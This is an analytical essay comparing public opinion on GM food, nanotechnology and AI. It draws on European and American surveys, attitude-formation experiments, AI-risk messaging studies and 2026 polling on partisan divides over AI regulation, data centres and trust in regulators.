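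The 2025 survey also asked people to name their food worries in their own words, before they saw any list. Only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology, while 28% mentioned chemical contaminants. Europe kept its strict law at a time when few people raised the subject unprompted. These surveys do not establish that spontaneous worry had faded, because the low figure comes from a single year and people may never have mentioned GM food very often.

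Even fewer people, 9%, chose "new biotechnology in food production", with genome editing as the example, as one of their main concerns. This was partly because people could choose only topics they had heard of, and only 37% had heard of this one, compared with 59% for GM ingredients. Among those who had heard of each topic, roughly a quarter were concerned about the new methods and about four in ten about GM ingredients. Awareness of the new methods had risen by eight percentage points in three years, so the gap may not last.

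### American doubts under permissive rules

Americans were less hostile to genetic engineering than most Europeans even before the disputes of the late 1990s and before any GM soybeans reached Europe. In 1995 polls that Mohorčich collected, 21% of Americans saw genetic engineering as a serious health hazard, compared with 39% in Britain, 57% in Germany and 65% in Sweden.

American doubts grew later. Gallup polls between 1999 and 2001 found that about half of Americans supported the use of biotechnology in agriculture and food production, while about four in ten opposed it. By 2005, support and opposition were equal at 45% each. Pew Research Center later asked whether foods with GM ingredients were better for health than other foods, worse, or neither.

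| Pew survey | Adults | Worse for health | Neither | Better for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,480 | 39% | 48% | 10% |
| April–May 2018 | 2,537 | 49% | 44% | 5% |
| October 2019 | 3,627 | 51% | 41% | 7% |

Most of the increase between 2016 and 2018 in the share of American adults who thought GM food was worse for them came from people who knew little science. This increase followed the public debate over Vermont's labelling law and the national law that replaced it, though Pew's figures cannot show that the debate caused it. By 2019, half of American adults held this view, more than two decades after GM food went on sale under rules that treated it much like any other food.

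### Why people thought the opposition was left-wing

These doubts had almost nothing to do with party. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Public opinion isn't always as polarized as you think* (2022), reproduces Pew's 2016 results by party and ideology. About 40% of every group thought GM food was worse for health. In both parties, 16% cared a great deal about the issue, while 39% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans cared to some extent.

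Commentators had nevertheless treated opponents of GM food as "the climate skeptics of the left", as a 2012 article in *Slate* called them. Gelman points out that the article relied on examples of left-leaning journalists and gave no figures on public opinion. A 2014 article in *Politico* had better evidence. The California Democratic Party had endorsed the state's 2012 labelling proposal and the Republican Party had opposed it, and Democrats had sponsored the great majority of state bills against GM food.

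So politicians divided by party on an issue that did not divide their voters. Many sponsors of bills and organisers of protests were on the environmental left, and people who follow politics closely could easily assume that ordinary opponents were too. Pew's question about health may have missed a real difference, since objections to corporate patents or weedkillers may be more common on the left. But in that case Democrats would probably have cared much more about the issue than Republicans, and they did not.

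### Scientists and the public

The gap between scientists and the public was far larger. In August 2014 Pew asked 2,002 American adults whether GM foods were generally safe to eat, and 37% said they were. That autumn it asked 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science the same question, and 88% said yes. This 51-point gap was the largest on any of the 13 subjects Pew compared, including climate change and evolution.

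Most members of the association do not work on GM crops, so the 88% figure reflects the views of scientists in general more than those of specialists. It also covers only whether the food is safe to eat, so a scientist could be among the 88% and still object to how companies use patents or want tighter control of weedkillers.

Some researchers deny that a scientific consensus exists. Stirling, Glover and Millstone (2015), in *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, cite a statement to that effect with more than 300 signatures. The signatures show that there are dissenters, but a survey would better measure how common they are.

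In Europe in 2010, people with a science degree were more likely than others to support encouraging GM food, but most still did not. The deficit model would not predict this result, and the European Commission report concludes that scientific education is no "magic bullet".

### More than two camps

Stirling, Glover and Millstone, who criticize the large seed companies, also object to calling the dispute polarized. In their view, the word lets enthusiasts place anyone with a question at the opposite extreme. A person might favour breeding with genetic markers, accept genes from related plants, reject genes from other species and dislike patents on all of them. Fischhoff and Fischhoff (2001), in *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, similarly warn that general statements about public attitudes oversimplify both the public and the technology.

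The 2010 Eurobarometer survey gave people four possible answers on synthetic biology. Of those surveyed, 3% approved without any special laws, 36% approved under strict laws, 21% would allow it only in very special circumstances and 17% would never allow it. A yes-or-no question would have split these people into two camps of about equal size and hidden that most of them wanted something in between. Views on GM food also varied but were lopsided, with 33% of Europeans "totally" disagreeing with encouraging it and only 5% totally agreeing.

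### How far to trust the answers

Many respondents had hardly thought about the subject they were asked to judge. More than 63% of Americans in the 1986 survey said they knew little or nothing about genetic engineering, and 39% of respondents in another poll of the period had never heard of it (Agres, *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*). The basic term became more familiar later. By 2010, only 18% of EU citizens had not heard of GM food, but 83% had not heard of synthetic biology.

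When people hold opinions weakly, their answers easily change with the wording of the question. In 2001, 29% of Americans said GM foods were "basically safe", but 47% said so when they were first told that more than half of the products in grocery shops already involved genetic modification. In another poll that year, 35% thought such food safe and 52% thought it unsafe. That poll mentioned changing the genes of farm animals as well as crops, and did not offer "no opinion" as an answer. One could use these polls to argue either that Americans accepted GM food or that they rejected it. A change over time in the answers to one question is therefore more informative than the percentage giving any single answer.

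People's survey answers can also differ from what they buy. In 1994, 55% of Americans said they would look for another brand or give up a product they often used if it was being genetically engineered. But shoppers bought Calgene's labelled tomato that year, and British shoppers bought labelled GM tomato purée two years later. A European project led from King's College London compared stated views with purchases in ten countries and concluded in 2008 that questionnaires were a poor guide to behaviour in shops. Purchases are also an imperfect test, because European supermarkets had by then removed most labelled GM food, so shoppers had little opportunity to accept or refuse it.

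### Which moved first, opinion or law?

When European governments passed the 1990 directives, most of their citizens were probably optimistic about biotechnology, so the governments were not responding to general public alarm. A year later the index was positive in all 12 countries and above 50 in seven of them. Denmark, which had passed its own law in 1986, had the lowest score.

Support for GM food fell between the surveys of 1996 and 1999. Environment ministers declared their halt on approvals in June 1999, but interviews for that year's survey did not begin until November, so some of the fall may have come after the halt and even because of it. The supermarkets' decisions, which came earlier, are better evidence that opinion had already turned against GM food.

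Although support for GM food rose in eight of the 15 countries between 1999 and 2002, while the halt was in force, the EU adopted its strict labelling and tracing rules in 2003. By 2005 support had fallen again in 13 countries. Compulsory labels might have contributed, but food makers avoided GM ingredients so thoroughly that few shoppers would have seen a label.

In 2010 support for GM food tended to be low in countries that banned GM crops and higher in those that grew them. The European Commission report suggests a link between private attitudes and public policy but does not say which influenced the other. The link could be loose. In Spain, support fell from 66% in 1996 to 35% in 2010, yet Spanish farmers remained the EU's largest growers of GM maize. Danish opinion hardly changed over the same 14 years.

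Public opinion and regulation diverged even more in the United States. By October 2019, half the public thought GM food was unhealthy, up from 39% three years earlier. Seven months later, the Department of Agriculture relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants.

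## Experiments on how attitudes to new technologies form and harden

American doubts about GM food grew under lenient rules, and polls alone cannot show what caused them. Experiments can isolate some causes because researchers randomly choose who sees a message and compare the groups. The results are easiest to interpret for technologies that most people have not yet thought about.

### Nanotechnology: the same facts, different conclusions

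In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The city official who looked into it had never heard of the technology. That month Kahan, Slovic and colleagues ran an online experiment with about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew just as little about it. They describe the experiment in a working paper, *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, and published the results as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

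About 1,500 people read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as better medical treatment and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then rated the balance from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

Kahan and colleagues also measured people's values on two scales. Hierarchists are more willing than egalitarians to let rank, sex or class decide who gets what. Individualists want less collective interference in people's lives than communitarians do.

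| Average rating | Description only | Description, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The extra information did not change the overall average, but it increased disagreement between people with different values. Hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians without it and more favourable with it, a modest relative shift of 0.32 points on a four-point scale. The informed group probably contained fewer than a hundred people of each type.

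The gap between the parties grew from zero to 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Kahan and colleagues misread this as an 89% chance that the effect was real. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the information had no effect.

The experiment also found that people who had known little about nanotechnology gave almost the same average rating with extra information (2.50) as without it (2.51). Many observers had expected such people to come to like nanotechnology as they learned more, because polls had found that the few who knew about it liked it. Kahan's explanation for the poll results, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), is that people who are already enthusiastic about technology hear about new kinds first.

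GM food did not follow this pattern, since Americans mostly did not divide over it by ideology as they heard more about it. Balanced information therefore does not always divide people this way, at least outside an experiment.

### Arguments first, facts later

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied what happens after people form a first opinion. In experiments published in 2011, they gave people arguments for and against GM food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might improve solar cells. Only some of the arguments included a research finding, such as one that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos.

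The arguments changed opinions, but adding a fact made them little more persuasive. People who had already formed a clear opinion then tended to interpret new facts as support for it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The first argument therefore affected how people understood later evidence, which makes this the closest experimental parallel to the idea that an early framing contest has lasting effects. However, the study covered only a matter of days, and none of the participants had a stake in nanotubes.

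The effect can also be weakened. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015), nationally representative samples of Americans read messages that politicised the science behind a new technology. Warning people in advance reduced the messages' effect and made scientific consensus more persuasive. Correcting the messages afterwards also helped, but less.

### People who would ban GM food whatever the benefits

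Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, argue that most American opponents of GM food would not accept it even if it were safe and useful. In 2013 they surveyed a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and income. Of the 803 people whose answers they analysed, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of those opponents, 71% also agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers call this group absolutists, and they made up 46% of the sample.

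Absolutists also felt more disgust when they imagined someone consuming GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. They averaged 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. The difference between the two kinds of opponent is about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

One part of the survey was an experiment that randomly varied whether the person in each story ate the food knowingly or unknowingly. In three of the four stories, respondents felt more disgust when the person ate it unknowingly. The researchers had not predicted this, but it fits Ron Herring's point about involuntary exposure.

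Nearly half of Americans say they would reject GM food however great its benefits. If they mean this literally, better products would not win them over, which would undermine the theory that GM food failed because it offered shoppers nothing. But people may agree with such a statement because they cannot imagine the benefits. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, point out that most people would also want child prostitution banned however great its benefits, although they oppose it precisely because it harms children.

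Gray and Schein reanalysed the same data to see what predicted support for legal restrictions on GM food. Among absolutists, perceived risk had a coefficient of 0.56 and disgust only 0.08. The coefficient for perceived risk was somewhat lower among other opponents (0.41), the opposite of what one would expect if absolutists ignored consequences. But Gray and Schein's claim that harm predicts judgments 30 times better than disgust is inflated. It seems to come from squaring the coefficients, which differ by a factor of seven. Causation could also run the other way, since people may rate GM food as risky because they already condemn it.

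The original researchers replied in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) then questioned the role of disgust in *What lies beneath?*. Using finer measures, they found that absolutism was associated with a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange events, a feeling they class as fear. A later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, defends the simpler view that people oppose GM food because they think it unsafe and of doubtful value.

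Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) have since repeated their survey with 1,599 people in the United States, Germany and France. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, they report that 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents said they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits. Opponents who gave this answer were also less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it. The answers therefore identify people with stronger views, even if those views are less fixed than the answers suggest.

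There is some evidence that opponents of genetically engineered food exaggerate how absolute their moral objections are. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 conference talk by the same three researchers, reported that moral opposition responds to counter-arguments about morality, so people can give up a view they hold as an absolute principle.

### What strong opponents know

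In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and the same three psychologists (2019) asked a representative sample of Americans how well they understood GM food, then tested them on general science. Five of the questions covered genetics, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. The more extreme people's opposition to GM food, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood it. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy.

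The pattern did not hold for climate change. The researchers suspected that Americans' views on it depend more on their political group than on what they know.

The study helps explain why campaigns to educate the public have had so little success, since people who are confident that they understand a subject have little reason to listen to a lesson on it. It does not show that ignorance causes opposition, because nobody assigned people to know more or less. The test was also mostly about science in general, so an opponent could do badly on it and still know a good deal about seed patents or weedkillers. Someone who objects on those grounds may reasonably feel well informed.

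### Labels in Vermont

All this makes opposition look hard to shift, but a change in Vermont law seems to have shifted it within months. Opponents of compulsory labels had long argued that shoppers would take them as a warning. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, and no other state's did. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, whose study appeared in 2018, combined surveys of Vermonters with national surveys from before and after that date, nearly 7,900 responses in all. They estimated the effect of the law as

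(Vermont after − Vermont before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

The subtraction removes any nationwide change in opinion. By this measure, the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%.

The estimate is valid only if attitudes in Vermont and the rest of the country would have changed similarly without the law. They may not have, because Vermonters had been arguing about the law for years. With only one state to study, any other event there at the time could also distort the result. Congress replaced the law within weeks, although many companies had already printed the labels. Still, the study measured how people reacted to a real policy, and it counts against the theory that strict European labels created the hostility they were meant to address. One explanation is that labels gave people a feeling of control, which would also fit the stronger disgust at eating GM food unknowingly.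 European shoppers rarely saw a label, so they had less chance to react this way.

### Warnings about AI

AI campaigners disagree about whether to warn people of human extinction or of everyday harms, and some fear that talk of extinction distracts from everyday harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about harms it was already causing, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

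A test by campaigners suggests that warnings about extinction are less likely than other messages to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18. From each set, people picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

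Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a campaign agency and a policy institute. Their paper openly aims to find ways to mobilise the public. But they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, and they take extinction seriously themselves, so the result doesn't obviously suit them. The method is a greater problem, because it ranks messages without showing that any of them changed anyone's mind. Someone who found all 18 messages convincing would still have had to call some of them the least convincing. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received one, about an AI therapist, pulled down the whole score for mental health.

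The two studies are therefore compatible, because a warning of extinction can raise worry about extinction and still be a poor way to get people to sign a petition. Neither study shows that any warning increases support for a particular law.

Longer exposure may have larger effects, at least on a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may want to seem persuaded. Readings on AI safety had much less effect on AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).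 They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI experiment that comes closest to measuring stigma is about political campaigning. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable, more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, and worse for their trust in the organisation behind it. They objected to the chatbot even when the purpose was the same, much as stigma against genetic modification extends to every GM crop. The result may not apply to other uses of AI, since earlier research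 found that people mind machines less in technical tasks than in personal or moral ones.

People may also oppose AI and GM food for different reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Disagreements about AI companions had more to do with values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship. If the public thinks similarly, new evidence could change minds about catastrophe more easily than about AI companions. However, podcast guests are hardly typical, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

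### Party cues

A technology can also become partisan because politicians take sides. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested this with Americans' views on oil drilling and immigration. People who were told the parties were far apart followed their own party's position more, paid less attention to the quality of the arguments, and became more confident in the opinions they formed this way.

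In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about an energy law. Party loyalty influenced their reasoning less when they had been asked to form an accurate opinion, or when they learned that the law had some supporters in each party. This suggests that an issue with supporters and opponents in both parties, as AI might be, is harder to turn into a test of party loyalty.

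Some evidence on attitudes to AI fits the theory of party cues but cannot confirm it. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, asked whether AI systems' output should be adjusted for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favour than supporters of other parties. The paper attributes this partly to signals from party leaders. But people may have chosen their party because they already held the values behind these answers. Only an experiment that varied the signals could separate the two explanations.

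### From ten minutes to thirty years

Kahan's experiment took people about ten minutes, and most of the others measured opinion just after a single message, but the lock-in claim concerns attitudes over decades. Experiments this short cannot show whether people will forget a frightening headline within a week or campaigners will repeat it for years until it becomes common knowledge.

People in experiments also have to read what researchers give them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that effects measured this way may not appear in ordinary life, where people can ignore a message or choose a source they already agree with. Choice could make real divisions weaker than those in an experiment, because few people pay attention, or stronger, because those who pay attention hear mostly one side.

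Researchers also cannot randomly assign food scandals or supermarket boycotts to countries. European retailers and ministers reacted to what they thought shoppers and voters might do next, so even a small change in opinion could have had large effects if it frightened a few supermarket chains. If no company or politician had a reason to respond, opinion could have changed a great deal without any effect.

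Kahan and colleagues thought nanotechnology might become as divisive as nuclear power, though they stressed that this was not certain. Nanotechnology never became a major political issue, even though people had readily divided over it after reading two paragraphs.

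## Opinion surveys on AI and the party divide

Unlike nanotechnology, AI became a major political issue in the United States. In December 2025, 7% of Americans named it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with. By early October 2026, 21% did, about as many as named crime or taxes, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Inflation was the choice of 61%.

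Pollsters ask Americans how worried they are about AI, whether they want more regulation of it, whom they trust to regulate it, and whether they would accept slower development if China did not slow down. In 2026 Republicans and Democrats gave fairly similar answers to some of these questions and differed sharply on others.

### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. For several years, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the two parties were equally concerned.

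Polls in 2026 found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans, by a margin that depended heavily on the question. The table compares Pew's result with figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

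| Answer | Source and date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 |
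| AI is bad for society | ABC News, October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI will lead to human extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The questions differ, so the table doesn't show how quickly the gap grew. But Navigator's question is quite similar to Pew's, which suggests that a real gap opened after mid-2025. Sampling error can't explain the largest gap. AP-NORC (2026) reports margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin for the gap between them is about √(4.3² + 4.7²), or 6.4 points.

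Democrats' concern about AI rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president. These early figures don't fit a pattern in which each party worries about AI when the other holds the White House. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably mattered more than who was in office.

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in mid-September 2026 he was attacking the people who made them. When AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults later that month, most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. Republican voters were probably getting only weak cues from their party, because its politicians were divided over AI in 2026.

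Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The latest rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

How often people use AI also predicts their feelings about it better than party does. In Navigator's poll, 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26% of frequent users. That 32-point gap is well over twice the gap between the parties. Using AI may make people less anxious, or anxious people may avoid using it.

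### What the worry is about

The parties differ most over AI's effects on issues they already argued about. In the ABC News poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. In the Annenberg poll, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected it to harm the environment. The gap was only nine points on privacy and on children's safety online, which the parties had not already argued about, and large majorities of both parties expected harm. On medical research, 57% of each party expected AI to do good.

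These answers don't look much like a stigma on AI as a whole. People judged its uses separately, much as Europeans did with medical biotechnology and GM food. In an ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally, which few shoppers could have said about GM soybeans.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, come closer to being stigmatised. Annenberg asked about them in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 93% of the people in the first survey also took part in the second. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. But the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39% over the same months, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

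Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report a July poll of 3,424 adults. About six in ten, including most people in both parties, supported limiting the number of new data centres. Most worried about the effects on electricity prices or local water, a concern the parties shared. They were divided over AI's wider effect on the environment, where concern had risen from 41% to 53% in a year, mainly because of Democrats.

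### More regulation, in general

In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little and 8% too much. By summer, 68% said too little, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

Wording affects the size of the party gap here too. When Navigator asked whether people wanted more regulation, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 13 points, compared with 22 on Annenberg's question. Annenberg's question also measures opinion of the government's record, and a Republican who likes Trump may hesitate to say that his government has done too little.

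Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that about three in four people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to set either strict AI rules or broad principles for companies to follow. Only 13% thought it should leave AI to the market.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation of AI, whether Biden or Trump was president. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation, lists a YouGov poll from September 2024, when Biden was in office, in which 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Trump's wanted the AI industry regulated more. Democrats were still more likely to want this two years later, under Trump. This part of the divide looks like the parties' usual difference over regulating business.

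Many AI polls come from organisations with a position to promote. Public Citizen also lists a January 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger AI rules. In that poll, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulation. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a more recent poll of 1,007 likely voters from web panels. People usually volunteer for such panels, whereas Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses. Only 55 of AIPI's respondents were Hispanic, too few to describe Hispanic opinion reliably.

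Who runs the poll seems to make little difference when the question is simply whether to regulate AI. Navigator, a progressive pollster, found 66% in favour of more regulation. Rasmussen Reports, a firm popular with conservatives, put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (September 2026).

A better reason for caution is that people answer these questions without being told what the rules would contain or cost. One person may be thinking of chatbots for children and another of power stations. Support for a general idea can shrink quickly once opponents attack a particular version of it, as happened with California's 2012 proposal to label GM food.

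### How trust in regulators changed sides

The sharpest change between the parties is in whom they trust on AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
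|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, distrust of the government was 16 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that it was 13 points higher among Democrats. This 29-point swing is not visible in the national figure, which rose by only five points.

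Trump had replaced Biden between the surveys. A settled view of AI, or of whether governments understand it, should not have switched between the parties when the presidency did. The timing also suggests that people were responding to who was president. In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Pew asked a slightly different question, and 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. By then Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, but had done little else that most voters would have noticed.

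Democrats may have been reacting to policy rather than to party. Most of them wanted more regulation and Trump offered less, which gave them a sensible reason to lose confidence. This explanation fits Republicans less well, because their confidence rose even though most of them also said that the government had done too little. Democrats still preferred federal leadership on AI to state leadership. In Annenberg's spring survey, fielded at about the same time as Pew's, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to. Among Republicans the figures were 47% and 15%, and many people in both parties were unsure.

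The company figures are harder to explain by which party governs. Companies don't change hands after an election, but the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. If Democrats come to see AI companies as allied with Republicans, the division could outlast Trump. It could also be an indirect effect of his presidency, because the heads of several large AI firms appeared publicly with him. But Gallup found that although Republicans were still the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, their trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

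Trust in the European Union as a regulator suggests that the party divide also has a more lasting cause. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% of Republicans. Democrats trusted the EU more than the United States to do this. Their view may partly have reflected their opinion of Trump, but the gap also fits a longstanding difference between the parties over regulation and international bodies.

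The best test of whether distrust of AI shifts with control of the presidency would be whether Republicans again become the more distrustful party if a Democrat takes office in 2029. So far, surveys have recorded only one reversal between the parties, using measurements from a few points in time.

Distrust of the government on AI was common in both parties. Even with their own president in office, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in it on the issue. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside both government and industry. A third picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% picked the AI companies themselves.

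### Neither party owns the issue

Polls on which party would handle AI better gave contradictory results, largely because they offered different response options. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead 51% to 46%, with almost everyone choosing a party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led 42% to 40%. Both leads were within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

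AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party on AI, and 39% did, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July whose AI policies people agreed with, 51% said neither party's. Voters who must choose a party mostly name their own, so polls that force the choice make AI look like a more partisan issue than it is.

The September poll *Trump and AI* (2026) shows how much naming a politician can widen the party divide. Among 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said safety mattered more to them in AI than innovation. But 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure, so even on this question many had no party line to follow.

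### Slowing down while China carries on

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

Agreement weakens when questions mention a rival country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to Politico's September poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split over whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead. Similarly, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults in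 the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was a highly important aim of AI policy, and that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reached a more confident conclusion. In its April survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. Change Research works mainly for progressive clients, but both results can be accurate. It asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, and someone could easily want safety testing but refuse a slowdown that China did not share. The polls were also five months apart, during which the warnings grew louder and Trump began arguing against them.

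This disagreement is more likely to last than the one over trust, because it is about what the country should give up and does not depend on who is president. Even so, "falling behind China" is a vague loss. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect US competition with China, 30% of people could not say.

### The November 2026 election

Few people seem to have voted mainly because of AI. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, reported in WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most said the economy or the state of democracy was the country's top issue.

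Local arguments over data centres may have mattered more. Data centres were a campaign issue in Ohio's Senate race, which the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, won. According to exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), people who opposed building one in their community voted for Brown. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so many of these people would have voted for him anyway.

### Other countries

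Europeans were much warier of GM food than Americans were, but the pattern for AI is closer to the reverse. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

In a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2024, more than six in ten people in the EU viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% said that workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. So the American majority for regulation is not unusual, and such a majority can form without high anxiety or a dispute between parties.

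Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own government varied far more, from 89% in India to 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

Worry about AI was lower in Europe, yet the EU had adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024. The law may have reassured people, as labels seem to have done in Vermont, but the surveys began too late to show whether Europeans were more worried before it.

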